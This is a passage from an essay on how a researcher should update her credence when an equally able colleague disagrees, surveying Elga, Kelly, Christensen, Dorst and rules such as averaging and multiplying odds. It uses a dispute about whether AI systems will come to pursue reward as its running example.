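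A persuader's skill matters less than one might expect when the persuader usually knows the answer. Briggs works through an example of Patrick Maher's in which Persi, a magician, tells you how a fair coin landed. There is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing, but he is so eloquent that you will be certain he is right in both cases. If he says heads, the probability that he knows is 0.9, and the probability that he guessed correctly is 0.05. So supposing you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads now should be 0.95, only slightly below the certainty you will feel. If Persi knew only half the time, it should be 0.75. If he always guessed, it should stay at 0.5.

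A researcher may also hear an argument well before she hears the reply. Suppose she has read Ngo's note but not Christiano's reply. Her credence starts at 0.5 and the note lowers it to 0.3, but she expects the reply to raise it to 0.45 on average. If she expects to judge the reply well, then to be coherent she should move to 0.45 before she reads it. When she forecasts how an argument will affect her, she should forecast her credence after allowing for the replies she hasn't heard. She should be warier of moving to 0.45 if she tends to side with whoever spoke last, because then being persuaded by the reply would be little evidence that it is right, just as with the note.

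### Arguments you cannot fault

Scott Alexander's "epistemic learned helplessness", his refusal to be moved by convincing arguments about ancient history, amounts to setting the likelihood ratio at about 1. This is reasonable for an outsider, who can fall back on what historians think. It is harder to do in one's own field. In 2022, specialists on reward were divided, so a researcher had no consensus to fall back on. If she distrusts every argument she finds convincing, she must also distrust the ones that brought her to 0.7, which would take her back towards whatever she believed before she started reading.

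In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl defends holding out against some arguments that he calls apparently flawless, meaning that you have spent time on them, find every step compelling and cannot expose a flaw. He argues that you can sometimes still know that the conclusion is false. People don't give up arithmetic because of a trick proof that 1 equals 0, or stop believing in motion because they can't say where Zeno went wrong. Fantl extends the point to controversial questions in politics, religion and science. Clever people work on both sides of these questions, often with methods that a layperson cannot reliably assess, so she could easily meet an apparently flawless argument against something she knows. He cites Thomas Kelly's suggestion that the best explanation for failing to find a flaw may be one's own limitations, in which case refusing to change one's mind can be a form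 of modesty.

Failing to find a flaw in an argument is weaker evidence for the argument the more often you miss flaws. Suppose the researcher whose credence is 0.7 hears an argument against her view, and she would certainly find no flaw in it if her view were false. Suppose also that the argument uses mathematics she barely knows, so she would find no flaw 80% of the time even if her view were true. Her failure should then lower her credence only to about 0.65. If she is an expert who would find no flaw only 10% of the time if her view were true, her credence should fall to about 0.19. Fantl accepts this contrast. He thinks that amateurism can protect knowledge, and that a writer who teaches readers to evaluate an argument makes it harder for them to dismiss it.

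John Stuart Mill held that someone who cannot refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring either opinion. Sarah McGrath makes the related point that neither party can settle a moral dispute by saying her own premises are more compelling, since each party finds her own more compelling. Fantl argues against always requiring a refutation, using the example of a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He can't explain how they got there, and the evidence would convince most people that he is innocent, but he remembers committing the murder.

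The murderer's memory, though, does not depend on the fingerprints. The researcher's 0.7 rests on the same kind of reasoning as her colleague's argument, and if she has misjudged his, she may have misjudged her own. Nathan Ballantyne describes someone in a similar position, who formed a careful view on an economic question fifteen years ago and now finds hundreds of relevant articles she has not read. Her old reasons still seem right to her, but Ballantyne argues that in many such cases the belief is no longer rational. Fantl's defence also starts with a person who knows something, and someone at 0.7 does not claim to know. The defence gives the researcher good reason to dismiss a technical argument outside her competence, but much less reason to dismiss one about training and goals, which she works on.

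### Ambiguous evidence and predictable drift

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that a person can predict which way her credence will shift on average without expecting to make any mistake. Before reading Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the 21st Century* and Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, he could easily predict that Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and Piketty less so.

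Evidence is ambiguous, in Dorst's sense, when you should be unsure what credence it supports. His main example is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows you a string of letters and blanks, which you can complete to make an English word only if the coin landed heads. If you find a word within the seven seconds allowed, you know the coin landed heads. If you don't, there may be no word, or you may have missed an obvious one.

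Suppose that when there is a word, you find it half the time. On the usual analysis, a failed search should lower your credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. You find a word a quarter of the time, so your average later credence is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

Dorst adds that you may be sensitive to whether the string looks like a word, without being able to tell for certain what the hint is. In his simple model, the rational credence after a failed search is 1/3 if there is no word and 2/3 if there is one you missed. The average is now

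1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 7/12

or about 0.58. The search is never less accurate than on the usual analysis and is sometimes more so, and you would be right to want to do it. Still, the coin is fair, and your credence beforehand should be 0.5. Nor should you adopt a particular later credence if you learn of it in advance. In the model, 2/3 is the rational credence only when there is a word that you missed, so if you somehow knew beforehand that it was going to be 2/3, you should be certain of heads.

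Dorst tested the idea on two groups. One group saw strings that could be completed into words when a coin landed heads, and the other saw them when it landed tails. Their average credence in heads ended at 57.7% and 36.3%, respectively. Other participants saw marbles from urns. The marbles could give strong evidence for one result and only weak evidence for the other, but they were easy to interpret, and these participants diverged significantly less. Dorst grants that this does not show that participants could have predicted their own shifts. It also does not show that the shifts were rational. A more conventional Bayesian would say that failing to find a word is itself clear evidence, and that somebody who finds none should lower their credence that there is one to 1/3.

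Dorst suggests, more speculatively, that arguments work similarly, because it is easier to recognise a good argument as good than a bad one as bad. Suppose an argument for a claim is as likely to be good as bad, and the claim has a probability of 0.6 if the argument is good and 0.4 if it is bad. If a reader's credence that the argument is good rises by 0.4 when it is good but falls by only 0.1 when it is bad, her average credence in the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.53. The effect disappears if she scrutinises the argument and is certain to find any flaw it has. If she has a middling chance of finding a flaw, scrutiny weakens the effect and can reverse it.

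Small shifts of this kind can add up. Dorst proves that someone can start at 50% on a claim and be nearly certain that she will end up confident of it, even though she expects each step in a long series to make her more accurate about the questions she cares about. The proof requires her to forget the details of each puzzle as she goes. He compares this with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's choice of graduate school in 1961. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths and most at Harvard rejected it, so Cohen could predict which view he would come to hold at each.

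An alignment researcher choosing between two groups that disagree about reward may be able to predict that she will come to share the view of whichever group she joins. Briggs's discussion of an agnostic student who expects to become a believer at an invented university suggests how the researcher should respond. If she regards joining purely as an education, she should adopt the expected view now. If she thinks it will corrupt her standards, she should not, and if she expects some of each, she should shift part of the way towards that view. On Dorst's account, she may be unable to defer to her future view even if her standards stay sound, because she will find the evidence on one side easier to recognise.

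### Deferring to an ideal self

In December 2025 Jesse Clifton proposed deferring to a self who has none of these failings. *Whose expected value?* is about effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and who often talk about "the" expected value of a project as though it were a fact about the world. Clifton suggests that they could mean the value an ideal agent would assign, someone with the same evidence as us but vastly greater powers of reasoning. Let E be our expectation of an unknown quantity and E* the ideal agent's. The principle, Ideal Reflection, is that

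E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]]

The principle uses only comparisons because people often cannot put a number on their expectations. In the dispute about reward, it implies that a researcher should think reward-seeking more likely than not exactly when she expects the ideal agent's credence in it to be above one half, on average. Unlike the averaging theorem, the principle holds the evidence fixed. The ideal agent has thought better about the same logs, without reading new ones, so the principle suits a dispute in which the two sides mostly lack each other's reasoning.

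An ideal reasoner would not be drunk or fall for a magician, and would already have thought of the reply. But she is hard to define. We would have to define her through some process of reflection, including reflection on how to choose our starting credences, and Clifton cites Carlsmith's argument that probably no single process is privileged. She might also think in "entirely different ontologies", dividing up the world in ways we have not conceived of. Clifton suspects that people who consistently asked what she would believe would become far more uncertain about the effects of their actions, and thinks this is a good argument for holding highly indeterminate beliefs.

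The researcher at 0.7 must also guess the ideal agent's credence using the same reasoning that gave her 0.7. She can be confident that a perfect reasoner would find her colleague's argument either sound or unsound, and still have no idea which. But she can observe her colleague's credence of 0.2, which shows where one capable person ended up after thinking about much the same evidence.

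## What it shows that an equally able colleague disagrees

How much weight she should give her colleague's 0.2 depends on how likely he is to be right about this question, compared with her. Philosophers have mostly studied the case in which she thinks he is as likely to be right as she is, and they call such a colleague an epistemic peer.

### Who counts as a peer

Gary Gutting, who is usually credited with the term "epistemic peer", defined peers as equals in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Later writers added equal familiarity with the evidence. Elga instead says that you count a friend as your peer on a claim you are both about to judge if you think that, should you disagree, you are equally likely to be mistaken.

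The words "should you disagree" affect who counts as a peer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of Taylor, who knows the basic facts about climate science as well as you do. Before she speaks, you think she is as likely as you to judge correctly whether global warming is happening. But you are so sure it is happening that, if she denied it, you would be 95% confident that she was the one in error. You therefore do not count her as your peer on this question in Elga's sense. Danny and Janice, by contrast, have taken the same mathematics classes, and when their homework answers differ, each turns out to be right 40% of the time and both are wrong the other 20%. Danny should therefore count Janice as his peer on the next problem.

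Whether someone is your peer in this sense depends on the question and the moment. Elga notes that someone can be your peer in arithmetic but less than a peer in disputes about euthanasia. The moment matters if, for example, you know that a friend, unlike you, cannot think clearly in hot weather. If you are 80% confident beforehand that she would be the mistaken one in a disagreement on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken when such a disagreement arises.

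Exact peers are rare. Matheson, in *Disagreement*, writes that he has probably met only one, himself, and that his earlier selves do not qualify. He also lists the conditions for a perfectly balanced dispute. One that he thinks people often ignore is that each side must have as much reason to believe that the other holds the opposing view as to believe that she holds her own. A researcher knows her own credence by introspection, but she usually knows her colleague's only from what he tells her, and she may be wrong about which claim it concerns.

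Exact peers are rare, but this matters less than it may seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you cannot tell which of them is heavier, you should usually act as if they weighed the same. Matheson argues that if you have reason to think you are slightly better placed than your colleague, you should still move quite far towards his view, though less far than towards a peer's.

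### The equal weight view

The encyclopedia breaks the equal weight view into three claims. A peer's disagreement gives you a reason to think you are mistaken (defeat). That reason is as strong as the one your own opinion gives you to think you are right (equal weight). Any reason for discounting the peer's opinion must be independent of the disagreement itself (independence).

David Christensen's restaurant case illustrates all three. Five friends agree to split a bill evenly. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and a friend who is equally good at such sums gets $45. Christensen thinks you should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. You could discount her answer because she has drunk more wine than you, or because you checked your sum and she did not, but not on the ground that the right answer is $43.

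Elga states the view as a rule about conditional probability. When you find that an adviser disagrees with you,

P(I am right) = P₀(I would be right | we disagree, in circumstances C)

P₀ is your prior opinion, meaning what you think when you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and whatever you know of the adviser's. It need not be an opinion you held earlier. Elga compares this to asking someone who has met Jennifer Lopez what they think of her, setting aside the tabloids. C is what you have learned about how the disagreement arose, such as how much scratch paper each of you had and how confident you each were. It must leave out the detailed steps of your argument, because judging whether those steps lead to the truth would mean thinking the question through again. Without that restriction, the rule would amount to conditioning on everything you know.

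C can include your reaction to the other person's answer. Suppose you calculate that each share of a modest dinner is $28, and your friend calculates $280. Her answer seems insane to you, and before doing the sum you would have expected to be right in a dispute where it did. So you may favour your own answer. But if $28 seems equally insane to her, and each of you has had to back down in about half of such disputes, you should again consider the two of you equally likely to be right.

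Elga also gives a version for degrees of belief, in which your credence in the claim should equal your prior credence in it, conditional on the circumstances in which you and your adviser evaluated it. Matheson points out that giving equal weight does not entail splitting the difference, though philosophers often take it to mean that. Two people who are equally bad at judging a question are also peers, and splitting the difference would not make either of them reasonable. How a researcher should respond to credences of 0.7 and 0.2 therefore depends on how reliable she and her colleague are, as well as on whether they are equals.

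### The horse race

Elga's main argument for the equal weight view uses a horse race. You watch the finish with a friend whom you consider exactly as good a judge as you are. You become confident that Horse A won, and she becomes equally confident that Horse B did. Suppose, contrary to that view, that you may now be 70% confident that you are right. Then you have some evidence that you judged this race correctly and she did not, and so some evidence that you are the better judge.

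Now suppose you disagree about 100 races and nobody tells either of you who won. If you are 70% confident that you are right each time, you should expect to have been right in 70 of them. If you treat the races as independent, you should be practically certain that your record is better than hers. But you have only compared her verdicts with yours and assumed that she made most of the mistakes. Elga thinks it absurd to conclude from this that you are the better judge, even if you are, so he rejects the 70%. The same reasoning rules out 30%, which leaves 50%. He then extends the argument from races to any claim that two people judge on the same evidence.

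Philosophers call this illegitimate way of confirming one's own reliability bootstrapping. A person does something similar if she concludes that her colour vision is reliable after looking at many walls and noting that each one is the colour it looks to her.

Kelly, the argument's chief critic, accepts in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that nobody should adopt a policy of being 70% confident in their own side of every disagreement. But he thinks you can sometimes learn from disagreements alone that someone is not your peer. Suppose a man at the first meeting of a seminar strikes you as perfectly sensible. Over the following weeks you disagree often, and his arguments and replies to objections seem weak. By the end of term you no longer consider him a peer. Kelly thinks this can be reasonable if the arguments really were weak, and unreasonable if you were too dogmatic to see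 their merits, even though the two cases might feel the same to you. This is a plausible exception to Elga's rule, but it depends on your having heard the man's arguments. The rule still applies to a researcher who has a list of her colleague's verdicts but none of his reasons.

### The case for standing firm

On what Elga calls the extra weight view, you may favour your own opinion somewhat just because it is yours. Its better defenders appeal to self-trust. David Enoch argues that because you cannot reason without relying on your own faculties, you cannot treat your own belief as one of two competing opinions. From your perspective, you are comparing a fact with someone else's denial of it. Enoch thinks you should lower your confidence in the disputed claim, but that you may also lower your opinion of the other person's reliability more than your opinion of your own. He accepts that this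 involves some bootstrapping, because he thinks a person who may never trust herself beyond her track record will end up a sceptic about everything.

Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, replies that Enoch counts the same disagreement twice. If you treat it as your peer's mistake, you have already accounted for it, and you are left only with the general knowledge that you are fallible. That knowledge is compatible with self-trust and is no reason for a large change. An actual disagreement also shows that somebody has gone wrong. Justin gives the example of two copy-editors who count the mistakes in the same texts. They agree and are right in 80% of texts, agree and are wrong in 10%, and disagree in 10%, where each is right half the time. So each editor's count is right 85% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when the other's count differs.

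Others say that each person has evidence they cannot share. Peter van Inwagen suggests that he may have an insight into a philosophical question that he cannot communicate to his opponents. Richard Feldman replies with an example in which two people look out of a window, and one seems to see the dean standing in the quad while the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience, but this gives neither of them a reason to trust their own over the other's.

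The right-reasons view, which Kelly defended in 2005, gives no weight to who holds an opinion. Suppose the shared evidence supports a credence of 0.2, which you hold, while your peer holds 0.8. On this view, you should stay at 0.2 and he should move to 0.2, because you have read the evidence correctly and he has not. The argument is that your opinion and his are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so they cancel out and both credences should depend only on the original evidence.

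Kelly has since given up this position, and his own example shows why. A mathematician working alone proves a famous conjecture. She shows the proof to a colleague, who examines it carefully and declares it unsound. Other colleagues independently do the same, until the whole profession has rejected it. The proof is correct, but it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain of it. Her colleagues' verdicts are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well she has reasoned rather than about the conjecture. If all the verdicts together should lower her confidence, the first should have lowered it a little.

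Kelly now defends the total evidence view, on which what you should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and the opinions people have formed about it. He objects that on the equal weight view the original evidence no longer counts. Suppose it supports a credence of 0.3, but you carelessly arrive at 0.7 and I carelessly arrive at 0.9. If we meet and average our credences, the equal weight view says 0.8 is now reasonable for both of us, although neither of us had good grounds for anything like it. Kelly thinks this makes a reasonable credence too easy to reach. On his view, a person who has understood good evidence is also better justified in thinking she has understood it than someone who has misread it, so the two are not in the same position.

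One reply from defenders of equal weight is to accept the result. If a logician makes a subtle error in a proof and a capable colleague also misses it, both may reasonably be confident that the proof works. Another reply, from Christensen, is that averaging was a reasonable response to meeting each other, but the 0.8 is still flawed because it rests on earlier careless reasoning.

Kelly gives no formula for how much each kind of evidence counts. If your friend says each person's share of the bill is $450, but the whole bill came to less than that, her opinion counts for almost nothing. If a great many peers reach a conclusion independently, their opinions can outweigh everything else. Most disputes in alignment fall between these extremes, where his view gives little guidance about how far to revise your opinion.

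### Whether conciliation defeats itself

A defender of equal weight knows that able colleagues reject the view, so by her own standard she should apparently stop believing it. This does not make the view false. A much weaker principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Christensen, has the same problem. It says that if you have thought about a question for ten minutes, and then learn that 1,000 people who know more about it have independently reached the opposite conclusion, you should give up your answer. Almost everyone would accept this principle, but if 1,000 experts rejected it, you would have to give it up too. Elga later argued that any fundamental rule for forming beliefs has to exempt itself, but other philosophers consider this reply arbitrary.

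In 2024 Jonathan Dixon argued that the charge also applies to the replies, because any defence of conciliation will rest on some premise that peers dispute. On his argument, conciliators should suspend judgement about the defence as well. Justin answers that this follows only if conciliating always means suspending judgement. If it means moving to a weighted average of people's credences, the average may remain high enough to justify believing the view when most peers are fairly confident of it and only a few strongly reject it.

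The reply shows that conciliation can avoid defeating itself. Justin does not count how many philosophers hold each credence, so the reply does not show that conciliation actually avoids this, and a researcher would be unwise to be nearly certain of any of these views.

He argues more broadly that many objections to conciliation are really objections to letting higher-order evidence affect beliefs about the world at all. He discusses a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel and then learns that at her altitude she may be short of oxygen. Pilots short of oxygen feel clear-headed but get such calculations right only half the time, so it seems reckless to dismiss the warning because the calculation looks fine. Justin does not claim to have settled whether higher-order evidence should count, but he thinks that if it should, conciliation with peers probably follows.

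### When she has not seen his reasoning

Most of this literature assumes that the two sides have told each other their reasons. Elga mentions the researcher's problem only in passing, when he asks how far to move if you don't know an adviser's reasons, or know them and don't find them compelling. The researcher has different evidence in these two cases, and the rival views about how far she should move are much closer together when she doesn't know the reasons.

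On the right-reasons view, she should keep her 0.7 if the evidence supports it. She cannot follow this advice, because her colleague's unheard argument might change her mind about what the evidence supports. It is also unclear how much evidence they share. If evidence means only data, they may share all of it, and she would have to work out for herself whatever her colleague has seen in it. If arguments also count as evidence, they have different evidence, and the view was designed for people who have the same evidence.

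To apply the total evidence view in full, she would have to weigh an argument she does not have. Kelly holds that considerations you are unaware of do not affect what it is reasonable for you to believe. He discusses a case close to hers when he compares disagreeing people to disagreeing thermometers. If I know nothing about how you reached your view, either of us may have considerations that would change the other's mind. He thinks it is reasonable to treat the two views even-handedly until I learn more. So the best-known critic of equal weight largely accepts its advice when each side knows only the other's conclusion, and departs from it once they can inspect each other's reasoning.

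A researcher's trust in herself may entitle her to rely on reasoning she has done, but it helps her little here because she has done no reasoning about her colleague's argument.

Under Independence, a person may not discount a peer merely because his conclusion sounds wrong. Critics think this condition is too strict. In one of Justin's examples, Rory learns that Max, normally her peer on common historical knowledge, does not believe the Black Death happened. Surely she may use what she knows about the plague to dismiss him. Christensen answers that she has other grounds for dismissing him, since Max is probably joking or has lost a bet. Justin instead narrows the condition so that it excludes only the reasoning the disagreement calls into question. Rory may then rely on a long article she has just read about the plague, because it goes beyond what she and Max both know. Justin admits it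 is unclear what she should do if Max has read the article too.

Even the narrower condition rules out the argument "he thinks AI systems won't pursue reward, but they will, so he is wrong." The researcher may still find her colleague's 0.2 absurd, and she can count that reaction among the circumstances, as with the $280 dinner. But it supports her estimate only if such reactions have been reliable in similar disputes, and her colleague may find her 0.7 just as absurd.

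Now suppose he has read her argument and still holds 0.2, while she knows only his number. They may have been peers before, but they no longer are on this question, because he has considered both arguments and she has considered only her own. Elga's rule can take this into account. Suppose that in their past disputes, each was right half the time when each knew only their own argument, but when one of them knew both arguments, that person was right two-thirds of the time. She should then think it only one-third likely that she is right. If she had read his argument and he had not read hers, it would be two-thirds. Few colleagues have kept such a record, but she can often tell which of them is better informed.

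A colleague can read an argument without understanding it, though. In 2022 Ngo was responding to an argument Cotra had already published, and she had not yet seen his reply, so he had the advantage at first. But he later decided that he had been disputing a narrower claim than the one Christiano was defending. A colleague who misreads the researcher's argument has no such advantage, so she should ask him to restate it before she gives his verdict the extra weight.

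### Rival schools and linked questions

The most common complaint about the equal weight view is that it would leave us spineless. Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, contrasts two friends who remember last week's lunch differently with two friends who disagree about socialised healthcare. Refusing to give ground about the lunch seems dogmatic, but it seems feeble to give ground about healthcare merely because an intelligent friend disagrees. The equal weight view seems to require giving ground in both cases.

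Elga replies that friends who disagree about politics are rarely peers on political questions. Ann and Beth, for example, disagree about abortion, but also about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Ann therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer and need not give Beth's opinion equal weight.

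Elga rejects the objection that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one big disagreement and set all of it aside, because she would then have too little left to form any definite opinion of Beth's judgement. Ann may respect Beth's mathematics or her taste in films, but whether those abilities carry over to ethics is itself partly an ethical question. Equal weight then gives no definite result. Simpson concludes that differences in peerhood cannot explain why we should respond differently to the two kinds of dispute. Kelly objects more specifically that Ann's view of Beth would depend on the order in which she learned the same facts. If she learned first of the many moral questions on which they agree, she would count Beth as a peer, and the ban on bootstrapping would stop her from revising that judgement when she learned of the disagreements. If she learned of the disagreements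 first, she would never count Beth as a peer.

Views in alignment cluster like this too. Someone who thinks AI systems will come to pursue reward may also think that the human case is weak evidence about AI, and that developers' selection for reward across many tasks is strong evidence. Someone in a rival school may reject both claims about the evidence. Each can then follow Ann's reasoning and conclude that the other has poor judgement about AI goals. They may even disagree about which skills are relevant, for example about whether success in building today's models makes a person better at predicting the motives of later ones.

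They can rely on Elga's reply less than they might hope. He says that two people who share most of an outlook but differ over one question and a few closely linked ones may well be peers or nearly so, and should give each other's views significant weight. The participants in the 2022 exchange seem to fit this description. They used the same account of reinforcement learning, and much of their disagreement was about how to interpret facts that nobody disputed.

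Suppose a colleague disagrees with a researcher on five linked questions, and she doesn't know his reasons for any of his answers. She may take these as five signs of bad judgement, but all five answers may follow from a single argument she has not heard. For example, accepting Turner's account of what reward does in training would change a person's answers to several questions about AI motives, and if the account is right, that person is right about many of them. Until she has heard the reasoning behind at least some of her colleague's answers, she should treat them as closer to one disagreement than to five.

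### The modesty debate

Effective altruists and the rationalists around LessWrong have argued about the same problem under the name of epistemic modesty. In 2017 Gregory Lewis published *In defence of epistemic modesty* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He defended a strong version, on which you should usually give very little weight to the view you personally find most persuasive and adopt something like the consensus of the relevant experts. His central argument, which is close to Elga's, is that an onlooker who knew only that two equally able people disagreed would have no reason to side with either, and being one of the two doesn't give you a reason.

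Lewis also answered the worry that modest people would stop contributing anything of their own. He suggested that they report two credences, one based on their own view of the question and one based on everything they know, including what other people think. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that people there already made a similar distinction between a person's own model of a question and what she believes after allowing for errors in the model and for her peers' opinions. The two sides therefore disagree less about principles than the debate's tone suggests, and more about particular cases.

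Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, from the same year, attacks modesty as a general policy. He argues that before you defer to an institution, you should ask whether its incentives would lead it to the right answer. His leading example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating far too little money. The officials who set its policy stood to gain little from getting it right, so he saw nothing arrogant in siding with the economists who criticised them. He also argues that a sensible person can use rules of reasoning that would lead a crank astray, such as trusting one's own arguments.

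Both points are good reasons not to defer to an official body or a large crowd. Kelly adds that a crowd's opinion is weaker evidence when its members have influenced one another, so agreement among a few people who reached a view independently may be stronger evidence than agreement among millions who did not. None of this is much reason to discount the view of one able colleague who has thought hard about reward and has every reason to want the right answer. A researcher may be entitled to trust her judgement that her argument is better than her colleague's, whatever a crank would think in her place, but she can make that judgement only after examining both arguments.

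## How far to move on a verdict without its argument

Until a researcher has examined her colleague's argument, she can treat his verdict as evidence and ask how likely he was to give it if it is true and if it is false. Suppose she has a credence of 0.2 that AI systems trained on reward will come to pursue reward, and he tells her that they will. She thinks he was 60% likely to say this if it is true and 20% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds go from 1:4 to 3:4 and her credence rises to 3/7, or about 0.43.

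Then he explains himself, and the argument is poor. She thinks he was twice as likely to argue this poorly if the claim is false as if it is true. Her odds fall to 3:8 and her credence to 3/11, or about 0.27. That is still above the 0.2 she started with, because his assertion tripled her odds and his argument only halved them. Her credence would have returned to 0.2 only if the poor argument had been three times as likely if the claim is false.

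The ratio of 3 depends on how readily he makes such claims as well as on how often he is right. A colleague who expects the worst of every training method might assert the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, which would raise her credence only to about 0.22. Declining to endorse the claim is also evidence. If she had asked the first colleague directly, the probability of his declining would have been 40% if the claim were true and 80% if it were false, so his declining would have lowered her credence to about 0.11. A researcher who counts the colleagues who volunteer a view but forgets those who declined to endorse it will become too confident in the views people like to volunteer.

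### Averaging credences and multiplying odds

Colleagues often report a number instead of a flat verdict. The researcher at 0.7 whose colleague holds 0.2 might split the difference and move to 0.45. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose that she multiply his odds by hers instead. They call the rule Upco, after the title of their paper. Her odds are 7:3 and his are 1:4, so the product is 7:12, a credence of about 0.37. For credences p and q, the rule is

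new credence = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

They agree that Bayes' rule is the correct standard, but applying it directly requires a likelihood for every number a colleague might report. With only two claims and two colleagues who report in tenths, a researcher would need credences over more than 300,000 possibilities.

Upco gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if the chance that he reports q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. If he rounds to the nearest tenth, he might have a 2/55 chance of reporting 0.2 if the claim is true and an 8/55 chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1/4, the same as his odds. On this assumption, a report of 0.5 is no evidence either way.

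A third option is to take the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which is the square root of their product. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) recommend geometric averaging when people's opinions rest on shared information, and multiplication when each person has private information. They think ordinary averaging can represent a group's opinions fairly but cannot be justified as a way of using the group's evidence.

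| Her credence | His credence | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

All three methods agree when the two credences are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides. Easwaran and colleagues point out that philosophers mostly discuss such cases, and suspect this has misled them into equating equal weight with averaging. Upco also gives the two opinions equal weight, in the sense that the result is the same whichever person holds which opinion.

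Averaging also makes it hard to rely on two experts at once. Suppose you would adopt either expert's credence if you heard it alone, and would average the two if they differed. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, cite a proof by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera that you must be certain the experts' credences will never differ.

### When two people at 0.7 should move higher

Easwaran and colleagues use an example from Christensen to defend results such as the one where two people who both hold 0.7 should end up at 0.84. A doctor is 97% confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug, and an equally qualified colleague who works it out independently is 96% confident of the same dose. The doctor should become more confident, because it would take two separate mistakes for both of them to be wrong. Averaging would make her slightly less confident.

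Pettigrew and Weisberg show that multiplying two people's opinions can combine their evidence. Suppose you and a friend start with no idea of a coin's bias, and each of you privately tosses it 20 times. You get 5 heads and your friend gets 15. If you average your opinions about the bias, you get a curve with two humps, which implies that the coin probably isn't fair and favours either tails or heads. If you multiply them, you get exactly the opinion you would have reached by seeing all 40 tosses, 20 of them heads. You don't need to know how many times your friend tossed the coin. The method works because your friend started with a uniform opinion and, given the coin's bias, your tosses are independent of your friend's.

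Two alignment researchers rarely start with a uniform prior about reward. They have usually read the same papers, and multiplying their odds would count those papers twice. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by dividing out what people already share. In their example, three friends in Southern California know that 80% of days are sunny. If one of them says there is an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, the others learn nothing new.

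The correction can change the result a great deal. Suppose two researchers both hold 0.7, and each has worked separately on the question since they last agreed. If they last agreed at 0.5, they should now move to 0.84. If they last agreed at 0.6, each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and they should move to about 0.78. If they last agreed at 0.7, neither has found anything that matters, and they should stay there. If they last agreed at 0.8, each has separately found a reason for doubt, and they should fall to about 0.58.

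A second opinion can add evidence even when it is based on the same data as the first. When two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill, they read the same total, but either can miscalculate without the other doing so. Easwaran and colleagues therefore treat the friends' answers as independent. Similarly, two researchers who separately reach the same conclusion from the same papers provide some check on each other, as long as they would not tend to make the same mistake.

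There may still be a limit to how far agreement of this kind should raise a credence. Suppose two meteorologists study the same data, and each is 75% sure that it supports a 0.6 chance of rain and 25% sure that it supports 0.4, so each estimates the chance at 0.55. Once they learn that they agree, they should be 90% sure that the data supports 0.6, which raises their estimate to 0.58. Agreement from more meteorologists can't raise it above 0.6, because it only confirms their reading of the data. Similarly, a researcher who thinks that today's evidence, perfectly understood, would support a credence of at most 0.8 in reward-seeking should not go above 0.8, however many colleagues agree with her.

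### The order in which she learns things

In *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, Wilson (2009) objects that if people average their credences, their final credences depend on the order in which they learn things. Suppose two people know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads. One has a credence of 0.8 that it is certain to land heads, and the other has 0.2. They see it land heads once, which doubles each person's odds. If they average before the toss, they both hold 0.5 and then move to 0.67. If they see the toss first, they move to 0.89 and 0.33 and then average to 0.61, even though they have the same information in both cases. If someone learns of the disagreement and the toss at the same time, averaging gives no definite answer.

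A researcher could face this problem if she read about a new experiment on reward-seeking in the same week that she learned her colleague's view. Multiplying the odds solves it only if shared evidence is counted once. Suppose Wilson's two people use Upco. If they compare first, their odds of 4:1 and 1:4 multiply to 1:1, and the toss takes them to 2:1, a probability of 0.67. If they see the toss first, their odds are 8:1 and 1:2, which multiply to 4:1, or 0.8, because they have counted the toss twice. If they divide out the extra count, they get 0.67 again. The geometric mean gives 0.67 in either order without any correction, which fits Dietrich and List's advice, since the two people have the same evidence.

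Averaging has a similar problem with several colleagues, because the result depends on the order in which someone meets them. In an example from Easwaran et al., a person with credence 0.3 meets someone at 0.5 and then someone at 0.8. Averaging each time takes her to 0.6, but in the opposite order she ends at 0.525. With Upco, she ends at about 0.63 either way. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, argues that conciliation as philosophers usually understand it violates the principle that the order of evidence should not matter.

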